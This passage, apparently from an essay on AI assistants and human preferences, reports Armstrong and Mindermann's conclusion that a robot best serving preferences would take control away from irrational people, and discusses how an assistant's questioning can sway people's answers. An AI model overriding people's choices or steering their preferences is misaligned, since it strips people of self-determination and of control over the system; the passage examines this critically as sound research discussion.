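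Treating a choice as a mistake also gives an assistant a reason to prevent similar choices. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an agent overrides people's rewards if it puts them in situations where their behaviour scores poorly on those rewards. This definition also counts failing to make an irrational person perfectly rational as an override. They conclude that a robot that best served human preferences would take control away from irrational people, and they acknowledge that their model does not represent self-determination.

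A designer could make the assistant ask each question in several ways and rely only on answers that stay the same. This would reduce the assistant's influence, but it would also discard the answers of people who had reconsidered. Somebody would still have to judge whether a person who changed their mind after hearing an argument learned something or just gave in.
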